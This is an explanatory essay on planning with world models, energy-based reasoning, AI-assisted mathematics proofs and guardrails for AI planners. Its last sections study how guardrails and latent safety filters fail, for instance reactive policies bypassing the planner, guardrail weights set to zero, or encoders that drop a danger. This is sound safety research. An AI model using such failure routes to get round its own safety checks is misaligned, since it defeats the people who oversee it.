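A planner needs some way to tell whether a partial plan is going well. Zhang and colleagues measured how steadily the planning cost fell as an expert carried out a task, on a scale where 1 means it fell throughout. Across four tasks, the values ranged from 0.48 to 0.75 when the cost was the distance to the final goal, and from 0.89 to 1.00 when it was the distance to the next subgoal. Even an expert's actions can therefore look like mistakes if the planner measures only the distance to the final goal.

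When subgoals are nearby, the cost does not have to be informative over the whole route. Masip and colleagues compared four world models on Push-T, and the best one had the least steady distance to the final goal, at 0.33, but represented the state of the block best. On the kitchen tasks, the same training method represented the objects worst and solved 6.8%, against 89.0% for the best method. A planner can therefore work without a good measure of overall progress if something else supplies the subgoals, but it still has to represent the objects it is moving. The top levels of HWM and H-JEPA find their own subgoals by measuring the distance to the final goal, so these systems cannot rely on outside subgoals.

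### Reasoning as energy minimisation

The same procedure can search for an answer instead of a movement. An energy function E(x, y) takes a question x and a possible answer y and returns a low number if they fit together. Reasoning then means finding

y* = the y that minimises E(x, y)

LeCun regards planning as one case of this. He treats an action as a variable that changes one state into another, and the energy as the cost of the states that follow.

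An arithmetic puzzle can take the same form. To find two numbers that add up to 10 and differ by 2, write

E = (a + b − 10)² + (a − b − 2)²

At a = b = 0 the energy is 104. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.125 moves the pair to (3, 2), where the energy is 26, and then to (4.5, 3), where it is 6.5. Each step halves the distance to the answer, (6, 4), where the energy is 0. If a must also be 5, the energy gains a term (a − 5)². Its minimum then rises to about 0.67, a sign that no pair of numbers meets all three conditions.

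*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes how to build an energy for a new puzzle from learned parts. In the eight queens puzzle, eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A network learns an energy for a single constraint, such as the rule that a row must hold one queen. To solve the whole board, the system adds up the energies for every row, column and diagonal, and searches for a board with a low total. The same parts can be combined differently to form other puzzles.

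Discrete puzzles are hard for gradient descent because it moves through fractional values. In the eight queens puzzle, suppose the energy only penalised rows and columns that don't add up to one queen and diagonals that add up to more than one. A board with an eighth of a queen on every square would then have no penalty, even though it isn't a solution. The learned energy has to assign high energy to such boards, or the search has to start again from many different boards.

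### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, applied this idea to language. An ordinary language model reads the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An Energy-Based Transformer takes in the text together with a candidate set of probabilities and returns a single energy. It starts from a random candidate ŷ and improves it with

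ŷ ← ŷ − α∇E(x, ŷ)

where α is the step size and ∇E is the slope of the energy with respect to the candidate. During training, the researchers run several of these steps, compare the result with the real next token, and pass the error back through all the steps to adjust the network.

The model can use extra computation to take more steps, or to start from several random candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. Extra computation improved predictions on unfamiliar text by as much as 29%, and helped more when the text was less like the training data. An ordinary transformer makes one pass for each token, so it cannot improve a single token this way, though it can write out more text before it answers.

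The improvement depends on details of training. On one set of unfamiliar text, using more steps and several candidates together gave the full method a gain of 18.7%. When Gladstone and colleagues trained without randomly varying the step size, the gain fell to 0.2%.

The researchers also compared the Energy-Based Transformer with an ordinary transformer by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The Energy-Based Transformer was slightly worse on the training text, at 33.4 against 31.4. It was better on a set of school mathematics problems, at 43.3 against 49.6, and on two of the three other test sets. The models were too small to answer many of the test questions, so the researchers measured how well they predicted the text instead of how often they answered correctly. The claim that the design would overtake ordinary transformers at full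 size extrapolates trends by a factor of about a thousand.

A low energy means only that a continuation fits the text, so a false statement can have a low energy if the training text repeats it often enough. The model searches at inference time, but it is not objective-driven in the sense used for planners, because it does not predict what would happen if somebody acted on its answer.

Puzzles give a clearer test, because a program can check every answer. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) reports results on very hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes for a network that repeatedly revises its answer to lower an energy. Correct answers settled at low energies, so the system could try several starting points and keep the answer with the lowest energy. Stopping once the answer had settled used 10.8 times less computation on Sudoku than running a fixed number of steps, and accuracy stayed high. These results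 support energy minimisation on problems with strict rules, but the network is not the Energy-Based Transformer, so they do not test how well that design handles language.

### When to deliberate

Stopping when the answer has settled is a simple rule for how long to think. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a more general one, which treats a computation as an action with its own costs and benefits. The value of a computation is

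expected result of the action chosen afterwards − expected result of the action the agent would choose now − cost of the time

and the agent should go on computing only while this value is positive.

The traveller's timetable works the same way if we replace the 5-minute check with 5 minutes of thought. A traveller who acts at once takes the bus, which takes 50 minutes. Five minutes of thought that settled whether the train was running would bring the average down to 45 minutes, so its value is 5 minutes. If the bus took only 25 minutes, it would be the better choice whether or not the train was running, and thinking about the train would waste time, however uncertain the traveller was. Uncertainty justifies deliberation only when the answer could change the action. But estimating the value of a computation also takes computation.

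Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a small network to choose, at each point, between letting a reactive policy take one step and calling a planner for a short, medium or long plan. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning takes half a unit for every step of the plan. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, five for planning and ten for acting, and is worth making if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to get as far.

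The reactive policy consists of four networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The chooser's inputs are the networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, and the same information from the last few decisions. It learns by trial and error to reach the goal quickly. The table gives the average cost per episode, which is mostly time, so lower is better.

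| Task | Learned chooser | Best fixed strategy | Always reacting | Reactive choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 | 44 |
| Fetch a key and open a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 | 24 |
| Move a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 | 77 |
| Find the way through a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 | 51 |
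| Steer around objects | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 | 20 |

The chooser beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks. Its advantage was large for the robot arm and for pushing boxes, where a box in the wrong corner can make the task impossible. The advantage was small where a single plan length already suited the task.

When Labiosa and Hanna removed the uncertainty score, the average cost rose from 24.1 to 36.8. Removing the record of recent decisions raised it to 43.5, so the record was more useful than the score for deciding when to plan. As the cost of planning rose, the chooser planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. This suggests it had learned more about when to plan than about how far ahead to plan. When actions sometimes had random effects, it mostly stopped choosing long plans, because the agent carried out each plan to the end without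 making new observations.

Labiosa and Hanna gave the planner in these tests an accurate world model to study the choice between planner and reactive policy by itself. Calling the planner in an unfamiliar situation was therefore always safe, though it took time. A learned world model may be wrong in the same situations as the reactive policy, so the chooser would also have to estimate the planner's reliability.

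In a final experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions while the chooser was training. The chooser called the planner in unfamiliar situations, which gave the policy the examples it lacked. As the policy improved, its uncertainty fell and the chooser called the planner less, until it used only the reactive policy.

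## Whether language models that reason in text deliberate

Labiosa and Hanna used a separate network to decide when an agent should plan. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also varies how much it computes, but it uses the same network for the reasoning and the answer. LeCun classed language-model agents as System 1 in his April 2026 lecture, where he also asked why AI systems can't solve a new problem the first time they see it, "by searching for a solution".

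LeCun (2024) had given his reasons in more detail two years earlier at Harvard. In *Objective-Driven AI*, he called models that write one token after another "doomed". He argued that their errors accumulate with length, that they perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output, and that they do not plan. He also said they are not good at mathematics, reasoning, planning or using tools such as calculators.

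### The argument from accumulating errors

Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens, LeCun's formula is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance of being correct. LeCun wrote that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

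If the model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of surviving errors falls to 0.0001 and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 90%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be repaired, but neither assumption holds for a model that reasons in text.

A wrong line in the working does not have to spoil the answer, because the model can write that the line is wrong and redo the calculation. One could define the error rate e more strictly, counting a token as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. But e may then be far smaller than the rate at which the model writes something false, and a value of 1% would be an arbitrary guess.

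It also matters whether errors are independent. At an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten errors on average. If one answer in five contains 50 errors and the others contain none, the average is still ten, but 80% of the answers are correct. Errors plausibly cluster this way, because a model that takes the wrong approach to a problem will make many related mistakes, while most tokens are routine when the approach is right.

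Even with repair, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length. If 99% of errors are repaired, the chance is 37% at 10,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 100,000. Longer arguments therefore need better checking. A second check that independently caught 99% of the remaining errors would raise the chance at 100,000 tokens to 90%.

LeCun's own planners limit a similar build-up of errors by replanning from new observations. A language model needs another source of correction, such as a calculation it can run or a proof checker. The text of LeCun's April 2026 slides no longer contains the formula.

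His 2024 slides cited a 2023 paper by Dziri, Choi and colleagues in support. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) links to the same paper when recalling how people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, which was a real but temporary weakness.

### How reasoning models work

An ordinary language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. To make it a reasoning model, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. A common version works like this:

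1. The model writes several chains of reasoning for the same problem, each ending in an answer. A chain can run to many thousands of tokens.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the tokens in chains that beat the average reward more likely, and the tokens in the other chains less likely.

If two of eight chains are right, for example, the average reward is 0.25, so each right chain has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

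When a model is trained with a reward that depends only on the final answer, nobody has to show it how to reason. Training makes a habit such as trying a small case first, rechecking a line or abandoning an approach more common if chains of reasoning that include it reach the right answer more often. These habits leave fewer errors uncorrected.

Chains of reasoning also help to answer LeCun's point about constant computation, because the limit he describes applies to each token and not to the whole chain. A network runs a fixed number of layers for each token, but every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence.

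Users can also spend computation on several separate attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 is right is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The exponential decay now helps the model, because it fails only if all 50 attempts are wrong. But a person or program must still pick out a right answer, and a random pick is right only 5% of the time. Taking the most common answer works if the wrong answers differ from one another, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake.

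A checker works better, as long as it rarely accepts a wrong answer. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, and 5% of attempts are right, then 84% of the answers it accepts are right. On a harder problem, where one attempt in 1,000 is right, only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't change these percentages. A planner has the same problem when its cost function underestimates the cost of a few bad plans.

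### A policy with more computation, or a search

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, so it accepts almost no invalid proofs. We can treat its result as a cost function that is 0 for an accepted proof and 1 for anything else.

A single chain of reasoning without such a checker comes from a learned policy that uses more computation. It can still involve deliberation if the model writes down several approaches, compares them and revises its choice. The model may also look ahead inside its layers, as Leela's chess network does. But training has fixed how the model judges approaches, and it has no separate cost function that a user could replace. A new instruction changes its behaviour the way a new goal changes the behaviour of a policy that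 takes goals as inputs.

A language model that generates many proof attempts and keeps those accepted by a proof checker such as Lean is searching against an objective at inference time. If the user gives Lean a different statement, the same procedure selects different proofs without retraining. The procedure doesn't need a learned world model, because Lean checks the actual proof rather than a prediction of it. LeCun has accepted that generating and selecting is a primitive kind of search.

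Checking each step of a proof gives earlier feedback than checking only the finished proof, which would not show which parts were right. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises a system by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, or about 2.5%, and proved 44 other conjectures. The low success rate means that many attempts use computation without producing a proof, but Lean's strict checking prevents false proofs from being accepted.

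### The mathematics results of 2026

That work appeared in May 2026, and much larger results followed. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025. The roles of search and checking differed considerably between results.

| Result | Search | Checking |
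|---|---|---|
| Better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (August) | 650 ideas, then about 60 subagents | Numerical tests and mutual review, then Lean |
| Navier-Stokes equations (September) | 10,000 agents | Lean |
| 372 open problems (October) | Mostly one agent and one prompt for each result | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Months of work by a mathematician with Claude | Lean |

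The search behind the August result is the best documented. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain zeros of a function, the ones that determine how the primes are distributed, all lie on one line. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and for a day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of itself that worked on parts of the task. They wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.

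They raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but didn't prove the hypothesis. The work took 31 million output tokens.

During this search, the checks could reject a formula that disagreed with a known zero, but they could not establish that an idea was right, since a formula that agrees with thousands of zeros may still be false. Claude produced the Lean proof, the one reliable check, only after it had found the result. The search also depended on a human's decision to continue. Claude was sceptical that it could make progress, and Sumner kept it going with messages such as "keep going". In Russell and Wefald's terms, he judged that further computation was worth its cost when the model's own estimate of its value was too low.

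OpenAI used far more agents in September to resolve a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents found that a solution of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution "blows up". Lean confirmed the proof.

The October results depended much less on large-scale search. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of these from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say that each result took about three hours of computation on average, or roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. They report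 that 63% of the results are complete solutions and another 27% solve special cases.

These results come closest in the table to showing what a learned policy can do when it has time to compute. They still involved selection, since OpenAI published results on only about 9% of the problems. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which suggests that its selection was good but let through some errors. An agent may also test its ideas as it works, even when it is given only a single prompt.

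Most of such systems' successes were general proofs, where the model has to find a whole argument. Fewer were counterexamples, which a model might find by trying examples until one disproves a conjecture, and which are often easy to check. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

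On 18 October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. As with the August result, the full formal check came after the discovery, in a Lean version the next day.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Humans guided this search much more closely than OpenAI's October work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work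 together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A person therefore supplied at least part of the long-range plan. The proof is strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but weaker evidence that the model can plan such a search alone.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unrepaired error, and the errors were independent, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. Every step is nevertheless valid, despite the decay in LeCun's formula, because a checker can find faulty steps, which can then be replaced before release.

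Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given, so it would also accept a proof of a slightly different statement. This would be like giving a planner the wrong cost function. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

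In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no hidden assumption.

Lean also measures only whether a proof is valid. Torres reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. A mathematician who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true would score the proof quite differently, but nobody has a program that computes that score.

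### Where more reasoning helps less

These results contradict LeCun's 2024 judgement that language models are not good at mathematics or reasoning. They also answer his April 2026 question about solving new problems by search, at least for mathematics. He could reply that he defines intelligence as accomplishing new tasks with little or no prior training. The theorems were new problems, but the models had trained on a great deal of mathematics, so proving theorems was not a new kind of task for them.

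Tasks that people find easy give his side better evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are simple to explain and surprising for a leading model to get wrong, arranged in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

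LeCun's formula fits this kind of test better than it fits a long proof, because a later correct answer cannot make up for an earlier wrong one. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on this exam, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbolic tasks. The 73% figure doesn't apply to AI errors in general, because the questions started from prompts that some model had failed. But the smaller benefit from reasoning is directly relevant to whether writing more text can make up for a model's other weaknesses.

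A likely explanation is that the text of a mathematical problem contains everything the model needs, while an encoder must first turn an image into numbers. If those numbers don't show whether two lines cross, a longer chain of reasoning cannot recover that information.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models are consistently weak on a larger set of visual tasks that people find easy. It contains 2,876 short questions in seven categories, from reading text in images to tracking objects. The researchers removed ambiguous questions and checked the visual evidence for each answer, so that errors would reflect the models' perception rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

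LeCun's more recent argument fits this evidence. In April 2026, before the large mathematics results, he granted that AI could write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wrote that predicting the next item "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences" but fails on "high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data" such as video and sensor readings. His standard example is that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. Artificial Analysis tested language models as robot controllers, and almost all of them failed the dishwasher task.

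This claim is narrower than the one he made about agents in the same lecture. Difficulty with continuous data would explain why a model perceives badly or moves a robot clumsily, but the model might still be able to compare and revise options once it has an adequate description of the problem. The dishwasher example isn't evidence that LeCun's alternative works better either, because planners with learned world models also struggle to handle objects.

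Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, cautions that the ability that let language models prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Part of the difficulty is that no program can check that a wedding plan will work, because guests may cancel, suppliers may be late, and the couple may not agree on what counts as success.

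A robot lacks such a checker too. It can try an action and observe the result, but some mistakes, such as breaking a plate, can't be undone. A language model could instead propose actions, and a learned world model and a cost function could check them before the robot acts. That combination would be objective-driven in LeCun's sense, though its checks would be far less reliable than Lean's.

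## Whether guardrails in the objective keep a planner safe

LeCun's argument that objective-driven systems can be safe also depends on checking actions before the system takes them. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he wrote that AI should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His planner minimises a task objective, which measures distance to the goal, together with guardrail objectives, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrails score every predicted state, so a plan that passes through a dangerous state gets a bad score even if it ends well. In a hierarchical planner, each level has its own guardrails.

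The argument has four premises:

1. Every action passes through the optimisation.
2. Learning cannot change the guardrails.
3. The guardrails recognise unsafe outcomes.
4. The world model predicts those outcomes before the system acts.

If all four are true and a safe plan exists, the system acts safely. This argument doesn't apply to a policy trained to behave well. Training makes unsafe actions less likely in situations like the training examples, but no separate term checks an action against a rule before the policy takes it.

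### What the architecture can secure

Engineers can make the first two premises true when they build the system, by connecting the motors only to the planner's output and storing the guardrail terms where no training procedure can alter them.

Some design choices can stop guardrails from keeping a planner safe. LeCun's 2022 agent turns practised skills into reactive policies, and a policy that acts without the planner bypasses the guardrails. The agent's configurator could also set a guardrail's weight to zero. A planner that uses the cross-entropy method can check every candidate plan and still carry out one it never checked, because the method usually returns an average of candidates. The average of two safe routes round a pillar can hit the pillar, so the planner has to check the final plan as well.

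If a guardrail's formula uses the encoder's output, retraining the encoder can also change which real situations count as dangerous, even though the formula stays the same. Some designs make the guardrail adjustable on purpose. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter that takes an image of the outcome to avoid as an input at run time. This avoids retraining for each new rule, but it lets whoever supplies the image set the rule.

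The third and fourth premises mostly depend on learning. Engineers can write the rule by hand if a sensor directly measures the dangerous quantity, such as the force on a joint, but the planner still has to predict that force. Other dangers, such as a bag of sweets being about to spill, have no sensor that measures them directly.

### A limit at 2

In his April 2026 slides, LeCun calls guardrails both "costs" and "constraints". The difference matters if we add the rule "never beyond 2" to the example of the point on a line. The point starts at 0, its goal is at 3, and its moves are planned two at a time.

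A hard constraint excludes every plan that breaks the rule. It acts like the wall that stood at 2 earlier, so the best plan again stops exactly there. A penalty leaves all plans available but makes violations more expensive. If the planner adds w(x₂ − 2)² to the cost whenever x₂ is above 2, the best plan ends at

x₂ = 2 + 2/(5 + 4w)

The plan reaches 2.22 with a weight of 1 and 2.04 with a weight of 10, but no finite weight brings it down to exactly 2.

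The size of the violation also depends on the task. If the goal is at 30, a weight of 10 lets the plan reach 4.44, because moving closer to the goal now reduces the objective by much more than the penalty adds. A penalty proportional to the overshoot, w(x₂ − 2), can stop the plan exactly at 2, but the weight has to be at least 1 for the goal at 3 and at least 55 for the goal at 30, so a designer can't rely on a weight chosen for one task to work for another. The hard constraint gives the same limit for both goals.

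Even a hard constraint applies only to predicted positions. Suppose real moves are 10% larger than the model predicts. If the point carries out its two-step plan without measuring its position between moves, it ends at 2.2. If it measures its position and replans after each move, it passes through 1.1, 1.60 and 1.82 and stays below 2. Replanning works here because each new plan spreads the remaining distance over two moves. A planner that looked only one step ahead would choose a single move of 2, and the point would reach 2.2 before it could measure its position and replan.

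Replanning does not correct a faulty measurement. If perception reads every position 0.3 too low, the point crosses the limit on its third move and ends near 2.3, even though every plan satisfies the constraint at the positions the planner calculates. Lowering the limit to 1.7 would prevent this, but it would also make a point with accurate perception stop at 1.7.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

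Control engineers have a standard way of slowing a system down before it reaches a limit. A control barrier function h is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and each action has to satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

where α is between 0 and 1. For the point, h(x) = 2 − x. With α = 0.5, no move may use up more than half the remaining distance, so real moves could be almost twice as large as predicted without crossing the limit.

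The classical method needs equations of motion and a barrier written by hand. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) instead uses a learned barrier in a latent representation. It reports that the barrier becomes unreliable when the optimisation moves into regions missing from its training data, and that a safe step in the latent representation can occasionally decode into an unsafe motion.

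A latent safety filter checks actions that another system proposes. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, first train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for states people have labelled as failures. Inside the world model, they then learn a value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. V is the worst score that will occur if the robot does its best to stay safe from now on. Take a car two metres from a wall that needs three metres to stop. It has not hit anything, so ℓ can be 2, but V is −1 because a crash is already unavoidable. If a proposed action leads to a state where V is too low, the filter replaces it with the action of a learned safety policy.

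In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A Dreamer policy trained with a penalty for knocking them over still knocked them over in 36% of 50 attempts. Adding the filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. On a real arm, an imitation policy spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four spills, only one sweet fell out. These results are direct evidence that checking actions can make a trained policy safer, but a 20% violation rate is far from a guarantee of safety.

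The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm, so a system doesn't need a full planner to have its actions checked. Reactive systems can therefore have this kind of safety too. Adding the filter does make them slightly more objective-driven, because it predicts and scores an outcome before each action.

A latent filter switches abruptly between a task policy and a safety policy, while a barrier function can correct an action smoothly. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) shows that the values current latent filters learn do not work as barriers. One reason is that the training data come only from the safety policy, so the values are inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which the barrier has to correct.

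### When the representation leaves out the danger

A guardrail cannot respond to a danger that is missing from its input. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it succeeded every time.

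In a second test, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, so the difficulty was predicting one. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the model also had a touch sensor in the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

The encoder may drop a danger even when it is visible in the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), using a JEPA world model from a paper LeCun co-authored. A ball had to cross a maze with a randomly placed block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's representation gave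 the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the filter could distinguish to only 10%. Using a separate encoder trained only on those labels raised it to 86%.

Mootz and colleagues set each filter to let through about 2% of unsafe actions, and all three met this target on average. But the filter on the planner's representation let through 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with its own encoder. A filter can therefore meet its overall target and still fail much more often on one kind of danger.

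The poor representation also made the planner less useful. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The filter on the planner's own representation cut these contacts to 1% and 3%, but it blocked so many safe actions that the planner reached only 39% of the goals. When the filter used the separate encoder, the planner again reached 72% of the goals, and 6% of episodes ended in wall contact and 1% in block contact.

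This is a difficulty for LeCun's design, in which the guardrails score states predicted in the world model's representation. A separate safety encoder needs a real image, so in this experiment it could check the next action but not the states predicted to follow it. The study covers one maze and one world model, and an encoder trained differently might keep the block in its representation.

### When the predictions are wrong

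Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained their filter on one brand of sweets. It still prevented spills when the bag's colour or the table's background changed. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The encoder probably represented the new bags well enough, but the world model had never learned how they move.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested filters on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the world model had learned. The existing filters did not prevent it from hitting an obstacle. One of them, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats states as unsafe when several predictors disagree. Inside the zone the predictors agreed but were all wrong, much as happened on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

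Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the representation of the next real image. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and uses the worst value of V within that range. With this filter, the car turned away in time. The filter also prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others when a real robot arm carried a tomato in a dustpan and the camera images were delayed. But it cannot react until it has observed some errors, so it would not help if the first error caused a failure. Cao and Bansal do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

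A planner can also keep a safety margin based on errors measured in advance. Suppose the point on a line has carried out 19 plans, and the largest overshoot was 0.2. If the next plan comes from the same conditions, its overshoot is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of being the largest. A planner that stops at 1.8, which is 0.2 short of the limit, would then cross the limit at most 5% of the time. This method, called conformal prediction, works however complicated the world model is.

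Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, used it with a JEPA world model. Their planner calculates the range of states that the measured errors could lead to and requires every state in that range to satisfy the constraint. The table gives the percentage of attempts that stayed safe.

| Task | No constraint | Constraint, no margin | Constraint with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
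| Keep a gripper below 9 cm while moving a cube | 0 | 25–31 | 94 |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 54 | 69–78 | 100 |
| Keep an arm's joint within set angles | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The constraint alone did little to keep the cube within the 9 cm height limit, probably because the planner tended to lift the cube higher than necessary, so the constrained plans ran along the limit, where any small error breaks the rule. The plan that stops exactly at 2 has the same weakness.

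### A guardrail test on LeWorldModel

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on LeWorldModel in simulated parking. The vehicle had to reach a space without hitting anything or leaving the area, and a car with a trailer also had to avoid jackknifing.

Their shield checks safety using the outputs of two small networks rather than the latent representation itself. One network converts the predicted representations into the vehicle's movement in physical units, and the other marks the forbidden areas in the current image. The shield widens the predicted path by a margin based on errors in 1,000 recorded trajectories. It accepts each further stretch of a plan only if the vehicle could still brake to a stop afterwards without breaking a rule. If not, it keeps the last stretch that passed, followed by braking. The planner applies the shield to every candidate plan and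 again to the final average.

The table compares the shield with a planner that adds a large penalty when a learned measure of clearance turns negative, and with GR00T, a robot policy from NVIDIA that Kim and colleagues trained further on the parking data. Each cell gives the percentage of 96 episodes that ended in a successful park, followed by the percentage that broke a safety rule.

| System | Car | Car with trailer | Car in a photorealistic scene |
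|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T policy | 15.6 / 77.1 | 3.1 / 26.0 | not tested |
| Planner with penalty | 29.2 / 36.5 | 35.4 / 41.7 | 57.3 / 12.5 |
| Planner with shield | 84.4 / 0 | 82.3 / 0 | 99.0 / 0 |

GR00T parked the car every time when it replayed episodes from its training, but this safe behaviour did not carry over to new parking spaces. With the trailer, the planner broke the rules more often than the policy despite its penalty, so a safety term in the objective is not enough to make a planner reliably safer.

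The penalty and the shield use different learned predictors, so the table does not isolate the effect of replacing one with the other. Removing only the shield from the full system is a cleaner comparison, and with the trailer it raised violations from 0 to 34.4%. Removing only the error margin brought some violations back in the first two settings and lowered success in all three.

Even with no violations in 288 episodes, the true violation rate could still be about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it allows a 5% chance of failure, covers only moments 0.2 seconds apart, and assumes that the map of forbidden areas is correct and nothing on it moves.

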